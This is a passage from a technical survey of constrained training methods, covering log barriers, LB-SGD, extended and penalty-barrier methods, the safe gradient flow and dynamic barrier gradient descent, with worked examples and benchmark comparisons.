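∇f(θ) + (μ/(−g(θ)))∇g(θ),

which is the gradient of the Lagrangian with μ/(−g) in place of λ. The barrier acts like a multiplier that needs no update of its own, because the current slack determines it. Take the chatbot whose average harm may not exceed 0.01, and let μ be 0.001. At an average harm of 0.004 the slack is 0.006 and the implied multiplier is 0.17. At 0.009 the multiplier is 1, and at 0.0099 it is 10.

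Where the gradient of B is zero, the model satisfies the KKT balance with λ = μ/(−g). The only KKT condition it fails is λg = 0, because λ times the slack −g equals μ. *Log Barriers for Safe Black-box Optimization with Application to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Usmanova, As and colleagues, 2024) uses this fact to show that any point where the gradient of B has length at most μ is a KKT point to within an error of μ, even in a nonconvex problem.

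Lowering μ moves the minimum of B towards the edge, because the multiplier settles near its true value and so the slack must shrink with μ. For the convex problem of minimising (x − 2)² subject to x ≤ 1, the minimum of B is at x = 0.952 when μ is 0.1 and at x = 0.995 when μ is 0.01. The implied multipliers are 2.095 and 2.010, and the true one is 2. The minimum never reaches the edge, but methods that correct the gradient step can avoid this displacement.

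In a convex problem with m constraints, μ also sets the accuracy. Let θ_μ be the minimum of B and θ* the constrained solution. The Lagrangian with the implied multipliers is convex and has zero gradient at θ_μ, so θ_μ minimises it. Its value there is f(θ_μ) − mμ, because each product λᵢgᵢ equals −μ. At θ* its value cannot be lower than that, and it cannot exceed f(θ*), because each λᵢgᵢ(θ*) is zero or negative. Therefore

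f(θ_μ) − f(θ*) ≤ mμ.

In the small convex problem with μ = 0.01, the objective at the barrier's minimum exceeds the best attainable value by 0.00998, just inside the bound of 0.01. A developer with ten constraints who wants an error of at most 0.001 can set μ to 0.0001. Gradient descent only approximates θ_μ. Usmanova and colleagues prove a similar bound, with an extra logarithmic factor, for a point whose barrier loss is within μ of the minimum.

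### What nonconvexity does to a barrier schedule

For the problem of minimising cos x subject to sin x ≤ 0.5, the barrier loss is cos x − μ log(0.5 − sin x), with x between 0 and π/6. Its slope,

−sin x + μ cos x/(0.5 − sin x),

is zero where μ = tan x · (0.5 − sin x). The right-hand side is zero at both ends of the range and peaks at about 0.065 in between. For any μ below that peak, the loss has a hump and then a minimum between the hump and the limit. At μ = 0.01 the minimum is at x = 0.503, with an implied multiplier of 0.55, close to the true solution at 0.524 and its multiplier of 0.577. No fixed penalty produces a minimum there, but the barrier does, because the logarithm curves steeply upwards near the limit.

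However, the slope at x = 0 is 2μ, which is positive for every μ. A path that reaches x = 0, the worst feasible point, stays there.

| μ | Starts that end at x = 0 | Minimum near the limit | Implied multiplier | Curvature at that minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | all | none | – | – |
| 0.06 | below 0.191 | 0.332 | 0.345 | 0.7 |
| 0.01 | below 0.021 | 0.503 | 0.550 | 22 |
| 0.001 | below 0.002 | 0.522 | 0.575 | 247 |

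The last column shows why barrier methods traditionally start with a large μ and lower it in stages, starting each stage from the previous solution. A small μ makes the loss curve so sharply near the edge that gradient descent needs tiny steps. At μ = 0.001, gradient descent with a fixed step size above 2/247, or about 0.008, cannot settle at the minimum.

This schedule is harmless in a convex problem, because B has no false minima at any stage, but in the cosine problem it can move x away from a good starting point. If training starts at x = 0.45, already close to the solution, with μ = 0.1, the barrier pushes x down to 0, and no later reduction in μ brings it back. Starting at μ = 0.01 instead takes x to 0.503, and lowering μ to 0.001 then takes it to 0.522. A smaller initial μ therefore works better here, but the threshold of 0.065 comes from a formula that nobody has for a neural network.

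The accuracy bound also fails without convexity. At x = 0.503 the objective is 0.01025 above its best feasible value, slightly more than the bound of 0.01. At x = 0 the gap is 0.134, however small μ is.

### Feasible starts and careful steps

A pure barrier needs a feasible starting point because the logarithm of a negative slack is undefined. The textbook solution is a preliminary stage that minimises the largest constraint violation until it falls below zero. Kervadec, Dolz and colleagues (2019) point out in *Constrained Deep Networks* that for a deep network this stage is as difficult as the original constrained problem, and suggest that this may be why deep-learning researchers largely ignored barriers. Fine-tuning can be easier, since the starting model already meets a relative limit like Entesari and Fazlyab's. L3Ms, a method for fine-tuning language models, also uses logarithmic barriers.

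Even from a feasible start, a finite step can jump over the barrier, because the algorithm evaluates the loss only at separate points and may never land on the edge, where the loss is infinite. With μ = 0.01 and a step size of 0.3, gradient descent on the cosine problem moves from x = 0.4 to 0.492 and then to 0.538, past the limit at 0.524, which makes the slack −0.013. If the program keeps using the gradient formula, the implied multiplier is −0.79, which rewards violation, and the next step takes x to 0.896.

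LB-SGD, the method of Usmanova and colleagues, prevents such jumps by recomputing the step size in every round. They designed it for settings such as tuning a machine, where each trial runs on real equipment and a violation can damage it. Let s be the slack, a the slope of g in the direction of the step, and M a bound on how quickly the gradient of g can change. A step of length r raises g by at most |a|r + Mr²/2. LB-SGD therefore requires

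r ≤ s/(2|a| + √(sM)),

which keeps the rise to at most s/2, so at least half of the slack remains after every step. With several constraints the smallest bound applies. A second cap on the step size accounts for the curvature of the barrier loss, which can increase sharply near the edge. At x = 0.4 in the cosine problem, the slack rule would allow a move of 0.051 and the second cap allows 0.041, so x goes to 0.441. By the time x is near 0.503, the step size has fallen from 0.13 to about 0.005.

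### The price of safety under noise

Noise affects a barrier more than a multiplier method because the barrier divides by the measured slack. Suppose the chatbot's true slack and μ are both 0.001, so the implied multiplier should be 1. If a batch of prompts underestimates the slack by 0.0009, the multiplier is 10. If another batch overestimates it by the same amount, the multiplier is 0.53. The average multiplier is then 5.3, even though the errors in the slack cancel. LB-SGD averages many measurements at each point to reduce this distortion. It also uses a low estimate of the slack and a high estimate of the slope when it chooses a step.

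Usmanova and colleagues prove that, with a probability that the user sets in advance, every point the algorithm visits is feasible. Their analysis, including the proof that the algorithm converges, assumes that

- the feasible set is bounded;
- the user knows upper bounds on the slopes of the objective and constraint functions, and on how fast their gradients change;
- the user knows a starting point with positive slack in every constraint;
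- near the edge, some direction changes all the nearly active constraints together, an extended version of MFCQ.

The user must also know how noisy the measurements are, and large errors must be rare.

The number of measurements grows quickly as the permitted error ε shrinks. Reaching an approximate KKT point of a nonconvex problem takes on the order of ε⁻⁷ measurements. Up to logarithmic factors, a convex problem takes on the order of ε⁻⁶, and a strongly convex one, whose barrier loss curves upwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere, takes ε⁻⁴. Halving the error therefore takes about 128, 64 or 16 times as many measurements, respectively. Without a safety requirement, the best possible rate for nonconvex problems is ε⁻⁴, so Usmanova and colleagues attribute the remaining factor of ε⁻³ to the safety requirement. If the learner sees only function values and has to estimate the gradients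 from them, the number of measurements also grows with the square of the number of parameters. In the nonconvex case, the point reached may be a poor one, like x = 0 in the cosine problem.

These rates also omit a constant that matters when there are many constraints. The proof requires the path to stay a minimum distance from the edge, and the distance it guarantees shrinks exponentially with the number of constraints. Even in the most favourable case, the guaranteed slack is μ/24 for one constraint and less than 10⁻¹⁹μ for ten. Actual paths may stay much further from the edge, but the theory gives little practical assurance when there are many constraints.

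In experiments with two to four parameters, LB-SGD was much faster than SafeOpt, which builds a statistical model of the unknown functions and searches for the global optimum. On a four-parameter quadratic problem, LB-SGD took 0.8 seconds on average, while a simplified version of SafeOpt took 213 seconds. The tradeoff is that LB-SGD seeks only a local minimum.

The largest test used Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot must reach a goal without hitting obstacles. The control policy had about 588,400 parameters. Usmanova and colleagues first trained the policy on an easier version with a larger goal area to get a safe starting point. When they switched to the smaller goal, LB-SGD kept all three types of robot within the limit on expected cost. An augmented Lagrangian had to find a new multiplier for the harder task, and its violations rose rapidly while it did so, but it ended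 with slightly better task performance. The safety theorem did not cover this experiment, because the costs and gradients came from a learned model of the environment and were biased, so the evidence that LB-SGD works at this scale is limited to five runs per robot.

### Barriers that continue past the edge

Kervadec and colleagues removed the need for a feasible start by replacing the steepest part of the logarithm with a straight line. Writing μ for the inverse of their parameter t, the term they add for each constraint is

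−μ log(−g) if g ≤ −μ², and g/μ − μ log(μ²) + μ otherwise.

The two pieces meet with the same value and slope. The implied multiplier still rises as the slack shrinks, but only until it reaches 1/μ, and it stays at that value outside the feasible set. Gradient descent therefore pushes back against a violation with a strong, constant weight.

With μ = 0.01, the cap is 100. In the cosine problem, the starting point x = 0.6 is infeasible, and the slope of the extended loss there is about 82. A step size of 0.001 brings x to 0.518, inside the limit, and x then settles at 0.503. A step size of 0.01 would move x past zero, and if the program holds x at the end of the interval, x is in the trap. A large μ causes a different problem. At μ = 1, the straight line covers the whole interval, and the method reduces to the fixed penalty cos x + sin x, whose minima are the two endpoints.

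For convex problems, Kervadec and colleagues prove that the mμ accuracy bound still holds if the solution of the extended problem is feasible. For deep networks, they support the method with experiments. They trained networks to outline objects in images using limits on each object's size and position, with few or no labelled pixels, and scored the overlap with the true outline from 0 to 1. On artificial images with both kinds of limit, the extension scored 0.945, a modified Lagrangian method whose multipliers can only rise scored 0.798, and plain descent-ascent scored 0.005. On prostate scans with several competing limits, the extension scored 0.813 and both Lagrangian methods scored zero. One of the multipliers in the modified method had reached an average of 350 million.

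Kervadec and colleagues attribute the advantage to how a barrier treats constraints that are already satisfied. A quadratic penalty on violations has no gradient for these constraints, so a step that repairs one constraint can break another. A barrier still has a gradient, which discourages steps that bring a satisfied constraint too close to its limit. This explanation is plausible, but none of the competing methods used an augmented Lagrangian or PI control, which can steady the multipliers. The limits were also derived from the true outlines, so they were consistent with one another, whereas safety limits that a developer writes by hand may conflict.

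De Marchi and Themelis (2025), in *A penalty barrier framework for nonconvex constrained optimization*, derive a similar shape in a more general way. They let a constraint be violated by up to z ≥ 0, add a penalty of αz to the loss, and use a barrier to keep g below z. A formula then gives the best z for each θ. With a logarithmic barrier −μ log(z − g), the resulting term is −μ log(−g) when the slack −g is at least μ/α, and a straight line of slope α when the slack is smaller. Setting α = 1/μ gives exactly the extension of Kervadec and colleagues.

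Keeping α and μ separate avoids needlessly steep slopes. In the cosine problem with μ = 0.01 and α = 2, the minimum stays at 0.503, but the slope at x = 0.6 is 1.09 instead of 82. The gentler slope returns fewer infeasible starts to the feasible region. From any x above 1.107, the path now climbs to π/2 and stays infeasible, whereas with α = 100 this happens only above 1.561. De Marchi and Themelis derive convergence results for nonconvex problems and stronger ones for convex problems, where they can guarantee optimality. The main practical advantage of their method is that the new loss is smooth and defined everywhere, so standard solvers for unconstrained problems can minimise it.

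### The Stochastic Penalty-Barrier Method

Penalty-barrier methods keep an explicit multiplier and pass the constraint through a curve that is quadratic on one side and logarithmic on the other. Ben-Tal and Zibulevsky introduced them in 1997 for convex problems. One of their curves is

φ(t) = t + t²/2 for t ≥ −1/2, and φ(t) = −¼ log(−2t) − 3/8 for t < −1/2.

The function φ(t) is increasing and equals zero at t = 0, so p·φ(g/p) ≤ 0 is equivalent to g ≤ 0 for any positive p. The method minimises f + λpφ(g/p), so the effective multiplier is λφ′(g/p). The derivative φ′ is 1 where g = 0, is greater than 1 outside the feasible set, and falls towards zero inside the set.

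Despite its name, this curve stays finite at the edge of the feasible set. It is logarithmic only when the slack exceeds p/2, and at the edge it is quadratic. Its behaviour there resembles that of an augmented Lagrangian, and it does not guarantee that intermediate models stay feasible.

Bosák, Kliachkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Penalty-Barrier Methods for Constrained Machine Learning*, adapt the method to neural networks as SPBM. Training begins with positive multipliers and every p equal to 1. Each round then has six operations.

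1. Draw a small batch of data. If the constraints compare groups of people or classes of image, the batch contains equally many examples from each.
2. Update each multiplier by λ ← γλ + (1 − γ)λφ′(g/p), where g comes from the batch and γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9 and g/p = 0.2, φ′ is 1.2 and the multiplier rises by 2%. Without the averaging it would rise by 20%, and noisy batches would throw it about.
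3. Update each p, keeping it between 0.1 and 1. One rule multiplies p by 0.99 each time, so it reaches 0.1 after 230 rounds. Another multiplies it by 0.9 + 0.1/φ′(g), which lowers p for violated constraints and raises it for satisfied ones. Bosák and colleagues often leave p at 1.
4. Compute the gradient ∇f + λφ′(g/p)∇g, summing the second term over all constraints, and add w(θ − θ̄). Here θ̄ is a running average of recent parameters and w is a fixed weight. The added part, called a proximal term, pulls the model back towards its recent average.
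5. Take one step with Adam.
6. Move θ̄ a little towards the new parameters.

The original method lets p shrink towards zero, which magnifies the noise in g/p. At p = 0.1, a batch error of 0.05 in g becomes an error of 0.5 in the ratio, and the lower limit on p caps the magnification at this factor of ten. SPBM adds a quadratic proximal term because the losses of many networks have kinks. In theory, a strong enough quadratic smooths them, but the theory assumes that each round minimises the combined function exactly, whereas SPBM takes a single Adam step.

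The cosine problem shows that the choice of p can matter. At the solution, the total curvature without the proximal term is 0.433/p − 1.155, which is positive only if p is below 0.375. With p left at 1, the solution would still be a local maximum of the function that the model descends. The proximal term can make the total curvature positive if w is large enough and θ̄ moves slowly.

### Eight tasks and up to 9,900 constraints

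Bosák and colleagues compared SPBM with Adam without constraints, the switching subgradient method, and a smoothed augmented Lagrangian that also uses a proximal term. The switching subgradient method takes steps to reduce the objective while the constraints hold, and to reduce the most violated constraint when they do not. The comparison used six classification tasks: three on predicting income from US census data, one on predicting the level of a person's profession from Dutch data, and two on classifying small images into 10 or 100 classes. The constraints limit the size of the network's weights in one income task and differences between groups or classes in the other five tasks.

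The benchmark reports test loss instead of accuracy. Each cell below gives the lowest average test loss, followed by the largest constraint value at that point. Lower is better for both. The constraint level is 2 in the first row. In the other rows, the second number measures how differently the model treats the groups.

| Task (constraints) | Adam | Switching subgradient | Augmented Lagrangian | SPBM |
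|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, weight size (6) | 0.41; 9.81 | 0.50; 1.92 | 0.41; 2.00 | 0.41; 2.02 |
| Income, by sex (1) | 0.42; 0.225 | 0.43; 0.112 | 0.42; 0.145 | 0.43; 0.111 |
| Income, sex and marital status (30) | 0.42; 0.369 | 0.57; 0.107 | 0.51; 0.109 | 0.52; 0.109 |
| Profession, sex and age (306) | 0.41; 0.595 | 0.63; 0.070 | 0.48; 0.134 | 0.47; 0.183 |
| Images, 10 classes (90) | 1.10; 1.03 | 2.11; 0.15 | 1.13; 0.63 | 1.13; 0.78 |
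| Images, 100 classes (9,900) | 2.90; 3.13 | 4.82; 0.14 | 4.64; 0.18 | 3.23; 1.47 |

On the first five tasks, SPBM and the augmented Lagrangian have similar losses, but the augmented Lagrangian has clearly smaller group differences on the profession task. Bosák and colleagues count the last task as a win for SPBM because its loss is much lower, but no method there produced both a useful classifier and equal treatment of the classes. The augmented Lagrangian and the switching method did no better than guessing, which gives a loss of 4.61 when each of the 100 classes gets a probability of 1%. They treated the classes equally only because they had learned nothing about any of them. SPBM did learn, and its largest gap between classes was 1.47, half of Adam's but eight times the augmented Lagrangian's.

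The tuning procedure made this outcome more likely. For the census tasks, Bosák and colleagues chose the settings with the lowest validation loss among those that met the constraints to within 10%. No settings met the constraints that closely on the image tasks, so they chose by validation loss alone.

The other two tasks train physics-informed networks, which learn to solve a differential equation. The objective measures how well the network obeys the equation, and the constraints require it to match known values at the boundary or the start. Here the Adam baseline used a fixed penalty. For the Helmholtz equation, which describes waves, average test losses were 0.25 for Adam, 0.10 for the augmented Lagrangian and 0.04 for SPBM. Most of these differences were no larger than the spread between each method's three runs. SPBM had the smallest boundary error, but at 0.003 it was still about 30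 times the constraint level of 0.0001. The results for the Burgers equation, a model of fluid flow, are more reliable because they varied little between runs. SPBM's loss was 0.315, against 0.365 for Adam and 0.389 for the augmented Lagrangian, and its constraint errors rounded to zero.

SPBM was also the slowest method. On the 10-class task, which had 90 constraints, one pass through the data took 0.86 seconds with Adam, 1.97 with the switching method, 1.94 with the augmented Lagrangian and 2.77 with SPBM. On the 100-class task, which had 9,900 constraints, the times were 1.92, 2.40, 4.00 and 5.86 seconds. SPBM took about three times as long as Adam on both tasks, which suggests that training with thousands of constraints is practical, although the two tasks used different networks.

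Bosák and colleagues prove no theorem about SPBM and leave open whether it converges on the noisy, nonconvex problems it was designed for. The 1997 theory covers convex problems without noise, so it does not apply to these. The evidence for SPBM is therefore limited to these eight tasks, with three runs of each.

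## Correcting each gradient step to respect the constraint

Step-correcting methods keep the original loss, whereas a barrier term changes it and therefore changes where training converges. They compute the usual downhill direction, check how fast it would raise the constraint function, and alter it only if the rise would be too fast. The idea comes from control engineering, where a safety filter makes small changes to the commands of a controller designed only to reach a goal.

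### A speed limit on the constraint function

Gradient descent with very small steps follows a smooth path, the gradient flow, along which the parameters move with velocity −∇f(θ). A step of size η covers η units of time on this path. If a method moves the parameters with some other velocity ξ, the constraint function changes at the rate ∇g(θ)·ξ. The control barrier condition limits that rate:

∇g(θ)·ξ ≤ −αg(θ),

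where α is a positive number that the developer chooses. Inside the feasible set, −g is the slack, so the constraint function may rise, but more and more slowly as the slack runs out. At the edge it may not rise at all. Outside, the right-hand side is negative and g has to fall.

For the chatbot with a limit of 0.01 on average harm, let α be 1 and the step size be 0.01. At an average harm of 0.004, the slack is 0.006, so harm may rise by at most about 0.00006 in one step. At 0.009, it may rise by at most about 0.00001. If harm is already at 0.03, it must fall by at least about 0.0002.

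Engineers call the function in this condition a control barrier function. Here it is g (or −g, in the sign convention most engineers use). Despite its name, it does not grow without bound at the edge as a barrier term does.

The condition keeps a path feasible because it allows the slack s to shrink no faster than the rate αs. After time t, at least s(0)e^(−αt) remains, and an exponential never reaches zero. If a path starts outside the feasible region, the same inequality makes the violation shrink at least as fast as e^(−αt). *Safe Output-Regulation Flows for Constrained Optimization via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) gives a more general form of the argument, with αs replaced by any increasing function of s that equals zero at s = 0.

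*On the Properties of Optimal-Decay Control Barrier Functions* (2025) cites Nagumo's theorem, which guarantees forward invariance even if the condition holds only at the edge, provided that the gradient of g is not zero there. Enforcing the condition in the interior as well makes the path slow down gradually, whereas a method that checks only at the edge has to change its velocity abruptly on arrival.

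### The smallest correction

Many velocities satisfy the condition, including standing still at any feasible point. Allibhoy and Cortés choose the one closest to ordinary gradient descent:

minimise ½‖ξ + ∇f‖² over ξ, subject to ∇g·ξ ≤ −αg.

The resulting path is called the safe gradient flow. The problem is a quadratic program, meaning its objective is quadratic and its constraints are linear. It is convex even when f and g are not, because the gradients of f and g are fixed lists of numbers at any given θ.

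With one constraint, a formula gives the answer. If −∇f already satisfies the condition, it is the closest velocity to itself and nothing changes. Otherwise the closest permitted velocity lies exactly on the limit, and the shortest way to the limit runs along ∇g. The answer therefore has the form ξ = −∇f − u∇g. Putting this into ∇g·ξ = −αg gives

−∇g·∇f − u‖∇g‖² = −αg,

and solving for u, then combining the two cases, gives

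u = max(0, (αg − ∇g·∇f)/‖∇g‖²).

Plain gradient descent would increase the constraint function g at the rate −∇g·∇f. The term αg is negative inside the feasible set, where it subtracts the allowed rate of increase, and positive outside, where it adds the required rate of decrease. Their sum is the excess rate that the correction has to remove. Adding −u∇g to the descent direction lowers g at the rate u‖∇g‖², so dividing the excess by ‖∇g‖² gives the weight u needed to remove it. Taking the maximum with zero makes the correction zero when there is no excess.

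The corrected velocity is a step on the Lagrangian with u in place of λ. In gradient descent-ascent, λ accumulates past violations, so it lags behind the model. The weight u depends only on the current point, so it avoids the overshooting that this lag causes.

With several constraints, the quadratic program has one condition per constraint, and a solver finds all the weights together. The program can be written with the weights as its only unknowns, so its size depends on the number of constraints, not the number of parameters. However, it needs a separate gradient for each constraint, and each gradient has one entry per parameter.

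### The cosine problem again

For minimising cos x subject to sin x ≤ 0.5, plain descent moves x with velocity sin x. The condition is ξ cos x ≤ α(0.5 − sin x). With α = 1, it produces these velocities:

| x | Plain velocity | Highest permitted velocity | Corrected velocity | Weight u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.199 | 0.307 | 0.199 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.389 | 0.120 | 0.120 | 0.292 |
| π/6, the solution | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.577 |
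| 1.0 | 0.841 | −0.632 | −0.632 | 2.727 |
| π/2 | 1.000 | none | none | none |

At x = 0.2, the path is far enough from the limit to follow plain descent. The correction begins at x = 0.257, and by x = 0.4 it has reduced the speed by more than two thirds. The path then approaches π/6 ever more slowly, and u approaches the Lagrange multiplier, 0.577. At x = 1.0, following the objective alone would move x further from the feasible set, but the correction moves it back towards the set.

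At π/2 the slope of sin x is zero, so no velocity changes the constraint function. The condition becomes 0 ≤ −0.5, which is false for every ξ. Problems start before that point because the required velocity grows in magnitude as the slope shrinks, from −7.03 at x = 1.5 to about −630 at x = 1.57. A vanishing constraint gradient is a weakness of first-order methods generally, but it is especially visible in a formula that divides by the square of the gradient.

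The cosine problem has a single parameter, so any motion either raises or lowers g. With more parameters, the correction leaves sideways motion alone. Allibhoy and Cortés use a problem with two:

minimise ¼(x₁² + x₂²) − ½x₁ + ¼x₂ subject to x₁ ≤ x₂ and x₂ ≥ 0.

Its solution is (0.25, 0.25), on the edge where x₁ = x₂. At (0.1, 0.1), also on that edge, plain descent has velocity (0.45, −0.3) and would leave the feasible set. The formula gives u = 0.375 and a corrected velocity of (0.075, 0.075), which runs along the edge towards the solution.

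### What α controls

The value of α affects the path of the flow but not where it comes to rest, because at a resting point ξ is zero and the condition reduces to g ≤ 0 for every α. In the cosine problem, braking begins at x = 0.046 for α = 0.1, at 0.257 for α = 1 and at 0.477 for α = 10. Once braking has begun, reducing the slack tenfold takes 23, 2.3 and 0.23 units of time respectively. A smaller α therefore makes the flow brake earlier and approach the constraint boundary more slowly. It also slows an infeasible path's return to the feasible region.

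As α grows, the braking zone shrinks towards the edge. Allibhoy and Cortés prove that the limit is the projected gradient flow, an older method that follows −∇f until it meets the edge and then removes the part of the velocity that points outwards. That flow is discontinuous at the edge and undefined outside the feasible set. For any finite α, the safe gradient flow is continuous and also works slightly outside the set. Allibhoy and Cortés note that computing a velocity takes about as much computation in both flows. But when a computer replaces the smooth path with finite steps, a large α requires small steps to keep the path stable and nearly feasible.

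### What the theorems guarantee

Allibhoy and Cortés prove forward invariance assuming that MFCQ holds at every feasible point and that f and g have continuous gradients that do not change arbitrarily fast. Under the same assumptions, a path that starts slightly outside the feasible set converges to it. Networks with kinks, such as those built from ReLU units, do not meet the assumption about gradients.

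MFCQ is needed so that a valid velocity exists near the edge and varies continuously. Suppose again that the chatbot is at its limits on both harmful help and needless refusals, with opposing gradients. If it drifts slightly over both limits, the two conditions require moves in opposite directions, so the quadratic program has no solution.

If MFCQ holds at a feasible point, the flow rests there exactly when the point is a KKT point, and the weights u are then Lagrange multipliers. Without MFCQ, the flow can leave the feasible set even from a solution. For example, minimising x subject to x² ≤ 0 has its solution at x = 0, where no multiplier exists. The condition there is 0·ξ ≤ 0, which restricts nothing, so the prescribed velocity is −1 and the flow leaves the feasible set.

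Inside the feasible set, the objective never rises. Since ∇f = −ξ − u∇g, and since u is positive only when the condition holds with equality, f changes at the rate

∇f·ξ = −‖ξ‖² + αug.

Both terms are zero or negative when g ≤ 0. Outside the feasible set, the second term can be positive, and f may have to rise. In the cosine problem, f starts low at x = 1.0 and rises as the path moves toward the feasible set.

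For a local minimum with no other KKT point nearby, the guarantee depends on the constraint qualification:

- If MFCQ holds at the feasible points nearby, every path that starts feasible and close enough converges to the minimum.
- If the extended version of MFCQ holds around the minimum, so does every path that starts infeasible and close enough.
- Convergence is exponentially fast if LICQ holds at the minimum, every active constraint has a positive multiplier, and the Lagrangian curves upwards in every direction along the edge.

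The exponential result explains why the correction works on the cosine problem when plain descent-ascent does not. Near the minimum, the distance across the edge shrinks at the rate α, and the distance along it shrinks at rates set by the Lagrangian's curvature in those directions. Curvature across the edge does not affect any of these rates. The cosine problem has only one parameter, so its only direction is across the edge. The downward curvature that makes the swings of descent-ascent grow therefore does not affect the correction's convergence, and x approaches π/6 at the rate α.

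Allibhoy and Cortés also have a result for paths that start far from a minimum. It assumes that the feasible set is bounded, that LICQ holds at every feasible point, and that the functions are real-analytic, meaning that a power series describes them around each point. Under these assumptions, every path along which the flow is well defined converges to a KKT point if α exceeds the largest curvature of the Lagrangian, upward or downward, at any KKT point. If the constraints are linear, α can be set to an upper bound on how fast ∇f can change. For the cosine problem, with the ends of the interval counted as constraints, the threshold is 1.155, the size of the curvature at the solution. The run with α = 1 converges even though α is below this threshold, so exceeding the threshold is sufficient but not necessary.

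None of these results promises a good KKT point. A path that starts exactly at x = 0 still stays there.

### Correction compared with a barrier

The corrected flow's trap at x = 0 catches fewer starting points than a barrier's does. With μ = 0.01, a barrier traps every start below 0.021 because it pushes away from the limit everywhere in the feasible set. The corrected flow applies no push that far from the limit, so any start above zero escapes. At x = 0.2, for example, the barrier's implied multiplier is still 0.033, whereas u is zero. Trajectories that escape stop at 0.503 under the barrier but continue to the solution under the corrected flow.

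Allibhoy and Cortés simulated six continuous-time methods on their two-parameter problem. The logarithmic barrier stayed feasible but did not reach the solution. A quadratic penalty left the feasible set and did not reach the solution either. A continuous version of descent-ascent, with multipliers that started at zero, left the feasible set before reaching the solution. The projected gradient flow stayed feasible and reached the solution, but its path had a sharp corner. Only the safe gradient flow and a method that projects onto the whole feasible set took a smooth, feasible path to the solution, and the latter may be undefined when the constraints are not convex. One small convex problem is not enough to rank the methods for training networks, but the differences follow from how each method works and would appear elsewhere.

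A barrier loss, however, is a single function, so a program can compute its gradient in one pass through the network and use it with any optimiser. A correction needs ∇f and ∇g separately, which takes more computation and memory.

*Safe Trajectory Gradient Flow Control of a Grid-Interfacing Inverter* (2026) relies on the flow's anytime feasibility to control an inverter that connects sources such as solar panels to the power grid.

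### Dynamic barrier gradient descent

Machine-learning researchers arrived at almost the same formula with a different aim. Gong, Liu and Liu (2021), in *Bi-objective Trade-off with Dynamic Barrier Gradient Descent*, wanted to balance two losses without tuning a coefficient. Their update is

θ ← θ − η(∇f + λ∇g), with λ = max(0, (φ − ∇f·∇g)/‖∇g‖²).

The function φ sets how fast g must fall or how fast it may rise. Gong and colleagues call it a dynamic barrier. *Stochastic Nonconvex Bilevel Optimization* (2026) notes that the term refers to this bound on the direction and isn't directly connected to barrier functions. For a constrained problem, φ must be positive outside the feasible set, zero at its edge and negative inside. The choice φ = αg satisfies this and makes λ identical to u. If the step size is also 1/α, the condition becomes g + ∇g·(change in θ) ≤ 0, so the step satisfies a linear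 approximation of the constraint. The method is then a simple form of sequential quadratic programming, a classical technique that solves a series of such approximations, usually with second derivatives as well.

A second choice, φ = β‖∇g‖² with β positive, serves lexicographic problems, where the task is to minimise f only among the points that make g as small as possible. For example, g could be a classifier's training loss and f the size of its weights. The lowest attainable value of g is unknown, so the developer cannot set it as a limit. With this φ, each step lowers g until ∇g is zero, and lowers f as far as that permits. A penalty with a fixed, finite coefficient cannot guarantee that g takes absolute priority.

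Lexicographic problems lack ordinary multipliers because ∇g is zero at every minimum of g. Gong and colleagues expect λ to grow without limit as training approaches such a minimum. They still prove that the smallest φ reached by time t falls in proportion to 1/t, and the smallest squared length of the step direction in proportion to 1/√t. In practice, the method may settle at a local minimum of g and optimise f there.

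Their algorithm uses the smaller of αg and β‖∇g‖², with α = β = 1 by default. Inside the feasible set, this is always αg, so the change has no effect. Outside, the second term prevents extreme velocities where the constraint gradient is small. In the cosine problem at x = 1.5, the corrected velocity is −0.071 instead of −7.03, so the path returns slowly but a computer can follow it. At x = π/2, the formula is zero divided by zero and still does not return the path to the feasible set.

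For constrained problems, Gong and colleagues prove, without assuming convexity, that the violation never grows and that the objective never rises inside the feasible set. If λ also stays bounded outside the feasible set, the smallest value that a measure of distance from the KKT conditions has reached by time t falls in proportion to 1/t. λ stays bounded if, for example, ∇g does not vanish anywhere between the starting level of g and the limit. Their analysis covers smooth paths with exact gradients and a single constraint. They recommend combining several constraints into one, since solving the quadratic program can require a lot of computation.

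Gong and colleagues go too far in arguing that multiplier methods are unsound for nonconvex problems, and that an augmented Lagrangian may not help if the squared violation is nonconvex. In the cosine problem, the squared violation curves downwards near π/2, yet the augmented Lagrangian still settles at the solution, as we would expect from the later local proof by Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien.

The experiments give clearer evidence that the method reduces tuning than that it enforces constraints. One set traced the best available trade-offs between two losses by solving the constrained problem at evenly spaced limits. The tasks included classifying film reviews and news articles with BERT, a small language model, while keeping its internal representations sparse. The method produced evenly spaced points along trade-off curves that bulge outwards, whereas weighted sums of the losses found only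 parts of the curves. In a fairness task with 5,000 census records, weighted sums gave a different and worse set of trade-offs.

In the lexicographic experiments, the method matched a tuned coefficient without any search. An image classifier for flower species reached 97.6% accuracy, compared with 96.6% to 97.7% for five fixed coefficients. For car models, it reached 91.6%, the same as the best coefficient. The gains were larger when labelled data were scarce. With 100 labelled images from CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 75.3% to 77.6%, but the averages varied by about two points over five runs. With 1,000 labels, both methods reached 94.5%. The experiments measured final accuracy and trade-offs, so they provide little evidence about whether intermediate models would obey a limit.

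Other researchers have since used the update for fine-tuning. *Text2Data* (2024) first trains a generative model on unlabelled data, then fine-tunes it on labelled data while keeping a second loss under a limit. *Stochastic Dynamic Barrier Perturbed Gradient Methods for Nonconvex Simple Bilevel Optimization* (2026) adds a positive constant to ‖∇g‖² in the denominator, so that the weight stays finite when the sampled gradient is close to zero.

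### Velocity limits that apply only at the edge

Muehlebach and Jordan (2021), in *On Constraints in First-Order Optimization*, start from mechanics. A wall exerts no force on a rolling ball until the ball touches it, and then removes only the part of the ball's velocity that points into the wall. Muehlebach and Jordan likewise impose ∇g·ξ ≤ −αg only for constraints that are at their limit or violated.

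If a path starts in the feasible set, this gives the projected gradient flow, and α has no effect. In the cosine problem, x moves at the full speed of 0.389 at x = 0.4 and stops abruptly at π/6. Outside the feasible set, the velocity is the same as in the safe gradient flow, and α sets the balance between returning to feasibility and lowering the objective.

Ignoring distant constraints saves computation when there are many of them. For example, a robot may have to avoid hundreds of obstacles, but only one or two are close enough to matter at a given moment. On random quadratic programs, the computing time of Muehlebach and Jordan's method grew roughly with the square of the number of variables, while that of CVXOPT, a solver that uses barriers, grew with the cube.

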